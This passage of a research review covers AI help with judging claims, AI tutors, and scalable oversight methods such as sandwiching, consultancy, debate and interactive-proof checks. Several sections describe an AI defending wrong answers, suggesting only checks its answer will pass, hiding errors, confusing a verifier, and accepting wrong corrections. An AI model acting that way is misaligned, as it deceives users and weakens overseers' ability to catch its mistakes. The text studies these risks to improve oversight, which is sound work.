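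The AI asked questions in some of the conversations, and Rani and colleagues looked at whether this made a difference. Guiding questions were associated with better detection of fakes on the new items afterwards (a correlation of 0.29) and slightly worse detection while the AI was present (−0.18), as desirable difficulties would produce. However, the 0.29 correlation was barely statistically significant, and it was one of many that the researchers calculated. Guiding questions were even more strongly correlated with accuracy before the conversations (0.46), so the AI may have asked more questions where people were already doing well. Randomly assigning people to an AI that asks or an AI that persuades would show whether the questions themselves help. Random assignment was the strength of the earlier experiment by Danry and colleagues.

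### Teaching people to check sources

Teachers have had more success with lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what others say about its source. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew described it in 2019 after watching professional fact-checkers, historians and Stanford students evaluate websites. In one task, participants compared articles on bullying from two medical groups. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body for children's doctors in the United States, while the American College of Pediatricians is a small group that broke away from it over adoption by same-sex couples. The students tended to judge the pages by how they looked and read, and most thought the College's page was more reliable. The fact-checkers opened new tabs and soon found out what kind of group the College was.

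People can learn to check online sources in a few lessons. In 2022, Wineburg and colleagues reported a study of about 500 American high-school students. Those who had six such lessons improved more than those who had their usual classes. The students took the test on their own, and studies of AI help mostly lack this kind of evidence. But Churina and colleagues cite research in which students still relied on weak signs of credibility after instruction, and in which the benefits faded without reinforcement.

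Althea also checks sources, but it does the lateral reading itself. It fetches ratings of a publisher's bias and accuracy, and the user decides what to make of them. With the sleep institute, the user would practise interpreting a rating but not leaving the page to look for one. That could explain why people kept the habit of asking for several checks without becoming more accurate on their own. An AI designed to teach lateral reading would have to send people to look up sources themselves.

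### What AI tutors leave behind

Experiments on schoolwork also show how far performance with an AI can differ from performance without it. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported that high-school students who practised maths with an unrestricted chatbot did better during practice than students without AI, but scored 17% lower in a later exam that neither group could use AI for. A version that gave hints written with teachers largely removed the harm. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that the students with hints still did no better in the exam than those who had practised without AI.

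Similar effects can appear quickly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments on arithmetic and reading comprehension with 1,222 people. After 10 to 15 minutes with an AI, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never used it. Giving up matters for judging claims too, because a reader who stops after one search may never find out who owns the sleep institute.

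Three larger trials of AI tutors in 2026 had mixed results:

- Google DeepMind, in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026), found that eight weeks of teacher-led use of its Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. Stronger students gained most.
- Oreopoulos and Low, in *One Click Away* (August 2026), studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee. The learning website Khan Academy produced small gains with an AI tutor, much like those it produces without one. Students seldom used the tutor.
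- Liu and colleagues, in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (October 2026), compared sections of the same courses at an American university, across 30 instructors. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, which may have kept students working through the material. This is only a guess, because the three trials differ in many other ways. All three concern school and university courses, where the material is correct and students know they will have an exam.

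### Has any AI gradually withdrawn its help?

Althea gave full help in the first session and none in the second, with no gradual reduction, although Churina and colleagues call their follow-up a "fading test". The AI that Rani and colleagues used offered the same help in every session. No published study appears to have tested whether an AI that gradually withdraws its help makes people better at judging new claims.

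Older teaching software gives some reason for optimism. In 2010, Ron Salden and colleagues reported two experiments with a geometry tutoring program that replaced worked examples with problems for the student to solve. Students learned more when the program based the switch on how well each student understood the examples than when it followed a fixed schedule.

Among tutors that use language models, the one in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* comes closest. It helps people write short programs. For each decision a program requires, such as whether a bus-fare surcharge applies before or after a discount, it gives up to three rounds of help. It first names the decision and points to where the answer can be found, then adds a hint, and then works through a similar problem. If the learner is still stuck, it gives the answer to that one decision. As soon as the learner uses the help,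 it returns to the lightest level.

In an experiment, 131 adults did one task with this fading tutor, another with a tutor that answered on request, and a third with one that only asked questions. They rated their frustration at 2.4 out of 5 with the fading tutor, 2.0 with the tutor that answered, and 2.7 with the one that only asked. The question-only tutor had a fallback for learners who gave up or stayed stuck, and it gave away the whole answer in 16% of sessions, compared with 6% for the fading tutor. Learners never took a test without a tutor, so nobody knows which one taught them most. The researchers say that finding out would take a whole course, with a delayed test and a new kind of task.

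A tutor that fades has to recognise when a learner has succeeded, which was difficult in the experiment because learners often didn't answer its questions. Some pasted in a corrected program or just said they were fine. Long replies were no better a sign of success than short ones, because what mattered was whether the reply was about the right decision. Similarly, a reader could write a thoughtful paragraph about whether weighted blankets are safe without noticing who owns the institute, and an AI that judged replies by their length would withdraw its help too soon.

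It is harder to check someone's skill at evaluating claims than at programming. A program either passes its tests or fails them, but a reader can reject a blanket claim out of general suspicion and be right by luck. The AI would have to check the reader's reasoning as well as their verdict.

Other systems don't fade their help gradually. *LearnAdapt Praxis* (2026) describes a workplace tutor that stops helping all at once when the learner starts an independent project. Ordinary assistants withhold very little help to begin with. In the university course that *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) examines, more than 95% of an assistant's replies explained or solved the problem. The amount of scaffolding students received did not consistently predict their scores in exams they took without it.

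A proper test of fading would need several groups, assigned at random and at the same time.

| Group | What comparing it with the fading AI would show |
|---|---|
| The same AI with constant help | Whether withdrawing help makes a difference |
| The same AI, withdrawing help on a fixed schedule | Whether it matters that the AI responds to each person |
| Practice without AI, with feedback on the answers | Whether the AI teaches more than ordinary practice |
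| No practice | Whether people who used the AI learned anything |

People would need enough sessions for the AI to withdraw its help in stages. The final test would come at least a week later and use new claims, both true and false, with the same rules about web search for everyone. Some people should practice on the claims that others are tested on, so that an easy set of test claims isn't mistaken for learning. Researchers would have to work hard to bring people back, and report what they knew about those who didn't return.

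A study needs fewer people if each person judges more claims. Suppose people get about 65% of new claims right, their underlying abilities vary by about eight percentage points, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups. With five new claims each, as in the Althea experiment, they would need about 320 people per group at the final test. With 16 claims each, as in Trattner's study, they would need about 130 per group, which means recruiting about 170 if a quarter dropped out.

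## Using questions and counterarguments to check an AI's own answers

In most of the research so far, an AI helped people judge claims from newspapers, forums or conspiracy theories. People also have to judge what an AI itself tells them. They can use the same methods, such as asking the AI for its evidence, the case against its answer, or a list of things to look up, but the AI is then helping to check its own claim.

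When an AI suggests ways to check its own answer, it may overlook the same things it overlooked in the answer. Suppose an AI tells a tenant that their lease lets them leave with a month's notice and, when asked what to check, suggests reading the notice clause. If it overlooked another clause that forbids leaving in the first year, it probably won't suggest checking that clause either. An AI that helps someone check a newspaper article also has blind spots, but they are less likely to coincide with the newspaper's errors. The problem is worse if training has taught the AI to defend wrong answers, since it could then suggest only checks that its answer will pass.

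Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, which means finding ways for people to judge the work of AI systems that know or can do more than they do. Developers need such methods for training as well as everyday use, because they train models partly on people's ratings. If raters prefer a convincing wrong answer to a right one, the model learns to produce convincing wrong answers.

### Questioning the AI directly

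It is hard to test whether people can oversee a system that outperforms every expert, because nobody can mark the results. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a workaround called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model does better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model, and experts mark the results only at the end.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version with an early AI assistant from Anthropic. Some participants answered multiple-choice exam questions on school, university and professional subjects. Others had five minutes to answer a question about a 5,000-word story, too little time to read it. All participants could question the AI however they liked.

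| | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| AI alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person questioning the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People who questioned the AI scored about ten points higher than they would have by copying its answers (the deference baseline), even when the AI used its best method. According to their notes, some asked for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. Some asked whether each option was true or false, restarting the conversation each time, and looked for contradictions. With the stories, they asked for quotations they could find in the text.

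Looking for contradictions in an AI's answers is similar to how Socrates questioned Laches, with the AI in Laches' place. It has the same weakness, because an AI will pass if its false statements are consistent with each other. The assistant also tended to accept people's corrections even when the corrections were wrong.

The experiment was small and made the task easier than real oversight. The results for each task cover four people, because Bowman and colleagues left out the best performer in each group, who had done better alone than the AI. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, and this helped them learn which ways of questioning the AI worked. On the exam questions, the AI's help raised their average confidence from 54% to 80%, slightly more than their accuracy justified.

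Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and doubted that skilful questioning explained the exam results. People had sent the AI an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have simply answered the questions they knew and copied the AI on the rest.

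A rough calculation shows how well that strategy could work. Suppose someone knows the answers to 43 of 100 exam questions, each with four options, and guesses the other 57. They get about 14 of the guesses right, for a total of 57, which is what participants scored alone. If they instead copy the answers to those 57 questions from an AI that is right 57% of the time, they get about 33 right, for a total of 76. The participants who questioned the AI scored 75, so they could have reached that score without any skill at questioning. The calculation favors the strategy by assuming that the AI does as well on the questions the person can't answer as on the rest.

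This strategy becomes less useful as AI systems learn more. It would improve the accuracy of an AI that was already right 95% of the time by only about two percentage points, because the AI would know nearly everything the person knew.

The number of messages is weak evidence, though, since people probably ask more about questions they find hard. It was also unrelated to accuracy on the stories. With the stories, people could compare the AI's quotations with the text, so questioning may have given them something to check for themselves.

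### Showing people the case for both answers

Oversight researchers often compare consultancy with debate. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer, and a person or a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers in front of the judge. Supporters hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so that the model with the true answer usually wins.

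In many experiments on consultancy, researchers assign the model an answer to defend, and half the time it is the wrong one, so someone who always believes the model scores 50%. Recchia and colleagues used open consultancy, in which the model defends the answer it would have given anyway. This is closer to how people use AI, and it sets a harder standard, because someone who always believes the model scores as well as the model does.

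In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Few participants would know the answers themselves. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had got three of each person's four questions right when asked directly beforehand, and participants knew that it was right most of the time. They gave a first answer, questioned the AI, and then answered again. Half of them also read the AI's argument for each option before questioning it, which the researchers hoped would make them consider the opposite.

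| | Both arguments, then questions | Questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 73% | 69% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.376 | 0.329 |

Accuracy rose from 55% to 71% across both groups, but people would have scored 75% by copying the AI. Of the 192 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, people answered 72 correctly. In 20 of these cases, the AI gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, about a fifth of all its errors, people got it to contradict itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. But the overall score implies that people also gave wrong answers to about 100 of the 576 questions the AI had got right, so they lost more correct answers by doubting it than they gained.

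People who read both arguments were more accurate than the others when the AI was wrong. If the four-point difference in the table came entirely from the questions the AI got wrong, they were about 16 points more accurate on those questions. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly more for people who read both arguments than for people who only asked questions.

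The arguments also worsened people's Brier scores, which here probably run from 0 to 2. Recchia and colleagues explain that people who hadn't read the arguments were more confident in the AI's answers, which were right three times out of four. They therefore scored better partly because they trusted an AI that was usually right, and they might have scored worse with a less reliable one.

Presenting arguments for both options also risks false balance, because one of the arguments always supports a wrong answer. This risk grows as the AI improves.

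### Research questions written by the AI

People who questioned GPT-3.5 had nothing outside the conversation to check its statements against. In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues let people search the web. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers estimated how likely each option was to be correct, then read an answer with reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. After that, they researched the question for about 20 minutes without using AI.

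Half of the people also received six research questions per answer, written by GPT-4 to help them check it. For example, one item asked for the better Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral, and the two options differed by one word. According to GPT-4's answer, the word in the option it chose meant "cry" and the other meant "scream". Its research questions gave high priority to looking up each word and low priority to finding out whether Lojban had nuances that affected the sentence.

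People with the research questions got 73% right, and people without them got 74%. The difference was not significant, and both groups scored slightly below the 75% they would have got by copying GPT-4. Ten more people, recruited separately, searched the web without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, but two others scored 50% and 58%. With only ten people, these results show mainly that some people are much better at researching answers than others.

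The research questions may have failed because many of them were poor. Experts reviewed the questions for the 12 items that GPT-4 had got wrong. Each set contained at least one question that seemed likely to lead a beginner to the right answer. But the experts judged only about 40% of all the questions to be this useful, and only about half of those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. GPT-4 often failed to identify which part of its answer was doubtful, much like the AI that missed a clause in the tenant's lease.

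The questions also made people move less towards GPT-4's answer when it was right, but had no such effect when it was wrong.

Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after searching the web, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements. Someone who looks up three of them and finds them correct may trust the conclusion more, even though the error is in another step.

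Paying for accuracy may have changed the result, though the evidence is unclear. The first 67 people earned the same whether or not they were right, and those with research questions did significantly worse (72% compared with 74%). The other 39 received $15 for most of the questions they got right, and for them the research questions made no significant difference. But other instructions changed at the same time, and 39 people could easily be too few to detect a two-point effect.

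### Tests with newer models

Recchia and colleagues used models from 2023. A current model would make fewer mistakes on these questions and might write better research questions, but its remaining mistakes could be harder to find.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. People chose between a true and a false statement about scientific and technical topics that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported early research. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half of the people began with a false belief about the topic.

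In the debate group, people read a debate between two copies of Claude, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and then chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. In the consultancy group, a single copy defended a statement the researchers assigned to it, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

The contrast between the two groups is less clear than it looks. The debate group began below 50%, so its members would have improved even by guessing. Judging by the percentages, each group had roughly 80 to 90 people, few enough that the nine-point difference between their final scores could also be due to chance. The evidence that debate helps is stronger if the results include other people who read a debate before discussing it in a group. Across both sets of people, 61.3% of judgements made after a debate were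 correct. That is clearly better than guessing, and nobody could have reached it by copying Claude's answer, because the two copies of Claude gave opposite answers.

It is also far below what people would have scored by asking a model. Before reading any debate, Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose the true statement 93% of the time and Anthropic's older Claude Sonnet 4 did so 85% of the time. Someone who replaced a trustworthy AI's answer with a debate would therefore make many more mistakes, although debate is meant for cases where people can't trust such direct answers. Carro and colleagues told their consultant which side to take, so their result doesn't show whether debate beats open consultancy.

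In this experiment, when people were at least 85% sure after a debate, they were right 75% of the time, though only about a quarter of judgements were that confident. An overseer could accept the confident judgements and send the rest to someone with more time or knowledge. People who discussed the debate in a group were no more accurate afterwards.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) reports a test in which people chose the legal provision to cite when reporting illegal content online. Some had ordinary explanations of the AI's advice. Others had "evaluative" assistance, which usually means setting out evidence for and against several options instead of recommending one. When the AI was wrong, people with evaluative assistance had about 11 times the odds of choosing the right provision compared with people who had ordinary explanations. For example, if 20% of people with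 ordinary explanations chose correctly, about 73% of those with evaluative assistance would. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 28 times the odds. This advantage applies only when the AI is wrong, so its importance depends on how often that happens.

People who notice an AI's error don't always act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's assessments of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the assessments. The experts caught 44% of these errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. But they changed only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, and 17% where it was right. An interface that asks people whether they agree with an AI may therefore need to ask separately what they will do as a result.

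### When a question counts as evidence

An AI can give a plausible reply to "Are you sure?" whether its answer is right or wrong, so the reply is little help in judging the answer. A useful check must be harder to pass when the answer is wrong. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) make this precise in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, where a question counts as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing the check, however the AI replies.

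The researchers take this idea from interactive proofs, a branch of theoretical computer science. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier can't redo all the prover's work, but can ask questions the prover doesn't know in advance. Zhang and colleagues adapt the theory to a human verifier who sometimes makes mistakes.

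Their main example is a conference schedule that an AI says has no conflicts. The organiser can check it like this:

1. Before talking to the AI, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that Lee's two sessions don't overlap.
2. The organiser draws one requirement at random and asks the AI for the relevant entries.
3. The organiser compares these entries with the original records. If they don't match, or the schedule breaks the requirement, the organiser rejects the claim.
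4. Otherwise, the organiser draws again from the full list. After a number of passes fixed in advance, the organiser accepts the claim.

If the list has ten requirements and the schedule breaks one, each draw has a one-in-ten chance of picking that requirement. The false claim therefore passes one check with probability 0.9 and *n* checks with probability 0.9ⁿ. This is 5.2% after 28 checks and 4.7% after 29, so the organiser needs 29 passes to bring the chance of accepting the false claim below 5%. The AI's replies can't change these probabilities, because the AI doesn't choose the requirement and the organiser checks the original records. If the schedule breaks more than one requirement, the organiser will tend to find out sooner.

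The organiser can also make mistakes. Suppose they get each check wrong 2% of the time, either missing a real conflict or seeing one that isn't there. The table gives the worst case for each kind of claim, assuming that the AI always supplies the right entries when the claim is true.

| Passes required | Chance of accepting a false claim | Chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 82% |
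| 20 | 13% | 67% |
| 29 | 5.02% | 56% |
| 30 | 4.5% | 55% |

With these mistakes, 29 passes just miss the 5% target, so the organiser needs 30. A true claim then has only slightly more than a 50% chance of surviving, because every extra check is another chance to reject it by mistake. Asking more questions can therefore make an AI's right answers less likely to be accepted, as well as its wrong ones.

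For a list this short, the organiser would do better to check all ten requirements once. With the same 2% error rate, the organiser would accept a false claim at most 2% of the time and a true one at least 82% of the time. Random draws don't help with longer lists either. A schedule with 100 requirements, one of them broken, would need 299 passes even if the organiser never made a mistake, about three times the work of checking everything once.

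Random questions save work when each one tests the whole claim. Suppose an AI multiplies two large matrices (tables of numbers) and a person wants to check the result without repeating the multiplication. In a test that Rusins Freivalds described in 1977, the person makes a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies it by the second matrix, and multiplies the outcome by the first. They then multiply the same random list by the AI's result. The two final lists always match if the AI's result is right, and they differ at least half the time if it is wrong anywhere. A wrong result therefore has at most about a 3% chance of passing five tests, each with a new random list. Each test takes much less work than the full multiplication.

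Follow-up questions in an ordinary conversation have no such guarantee, because the AI's replies influence what the person asks next. An AI that talked at length about room bookings could keep the organiser from asking about the speakers. Zhang and colleagues suggest setting aside some of the questions for random checks. The organiser could toss a coin before each question, then check a random requirement on heads and follow up a suspicion on tails. With ten requirements and no human error, they would then need 59 passes instead of 29. The organiser can still ask for clarification to help decide where to look, but doesn't count the replies as evidence.

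The organiser can also reject false claims reliably without trusting the AI, provided they carry out the checks properly. To accept true claims, they need the AI to supply the right entries, so an uncooperative AI can make a true claim fail. It can't make a false claim pass more often than the calculation allows, with one exception that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. An AI could present accurate records so confusingly that people made more mistakes than the calculation assumed.

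Few everyday claims come with a complete list of requirements. For example, nobody can list everything besides a phone ban that might have raised a school's exam results. But the tenant can use part of the idea by reading every clause of the lease, not just the ones the AI recommends. Even a perfect check shows only that the claim fits the records. If the records are out of date, a schedule can pass every test and still put Lee at the wrong session.

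Zhang and colleagues have not tested the method on people. Their simulations used one language model as the prover and another as the verifier, and the verifier asked its own questions instead of using random checks with a fixed target. On a set of 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked answers from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Answers that Haiku accepted and Sonnet never changed were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers without a change but only 25% of its right ones. Even long questioning may not reveal whether an answer is true if the verifier lacks the relevant knowledge.

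### Which moves need a trustworthy helper

The five dialogue moves differ in how much they depend on the AI that gave the answer.

| Dialogue move | What can go wrong when the AI checks itself | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding question | It asks about parts of the answer that are right | The person draws questions from a list the AI didn't write |
| Metacognitive prompt | Very little, since the same prompt suits any answer | The prompt appears before the AI's answer |
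| Opposing argument | It makes a weak case against a wrong answer, or a strong one against a right answer | Another model makes the case, and the person checks its facts |
| Confidence elicitation | The AI's own confidence influences the rating | The person gives a rating first, and someone else supplies the right answers for scoring |
| Staged help with evidence | It leaves out evidence against its answer | The person looks for evidence in the original sources |

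Metacognitive prompts and confidence ratings are the easiest methods to apply to an AI's own answers, because the AI can use them without knowing whether its answer is right. They also achieve the least by themselves. A tenant who writes "60% sure" has a reason to reread the lease, but still doesn't know which clause matters.

Guiding questions and staged evidence depend most on a trustworthy helper. They work when the AI can identify where an argument is weak, but an AI that could do this for its own answer could often have corrected it already. The questions may still help when an AI has been careless, since asking it to check again can lead it to find a mistake. They offer little protection against an error the AI repeats every time, and none against an AI that is trying to hide something.

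Opposing arguments fall between these extremes. Debate doesn't require people to trust either model, but at least one model must find the flaw in the wrong answer. Two copies of the same model are likely to overlook the same clause. A model from another developer might notice it, though models that learned from similar text can share mistakes too. The tenant would gain more from a second AI if it read the lease before seeing the first AI's answer, because an answer easily shapes what a checker finds, as people's own searches in the GPT-4 experiment show.
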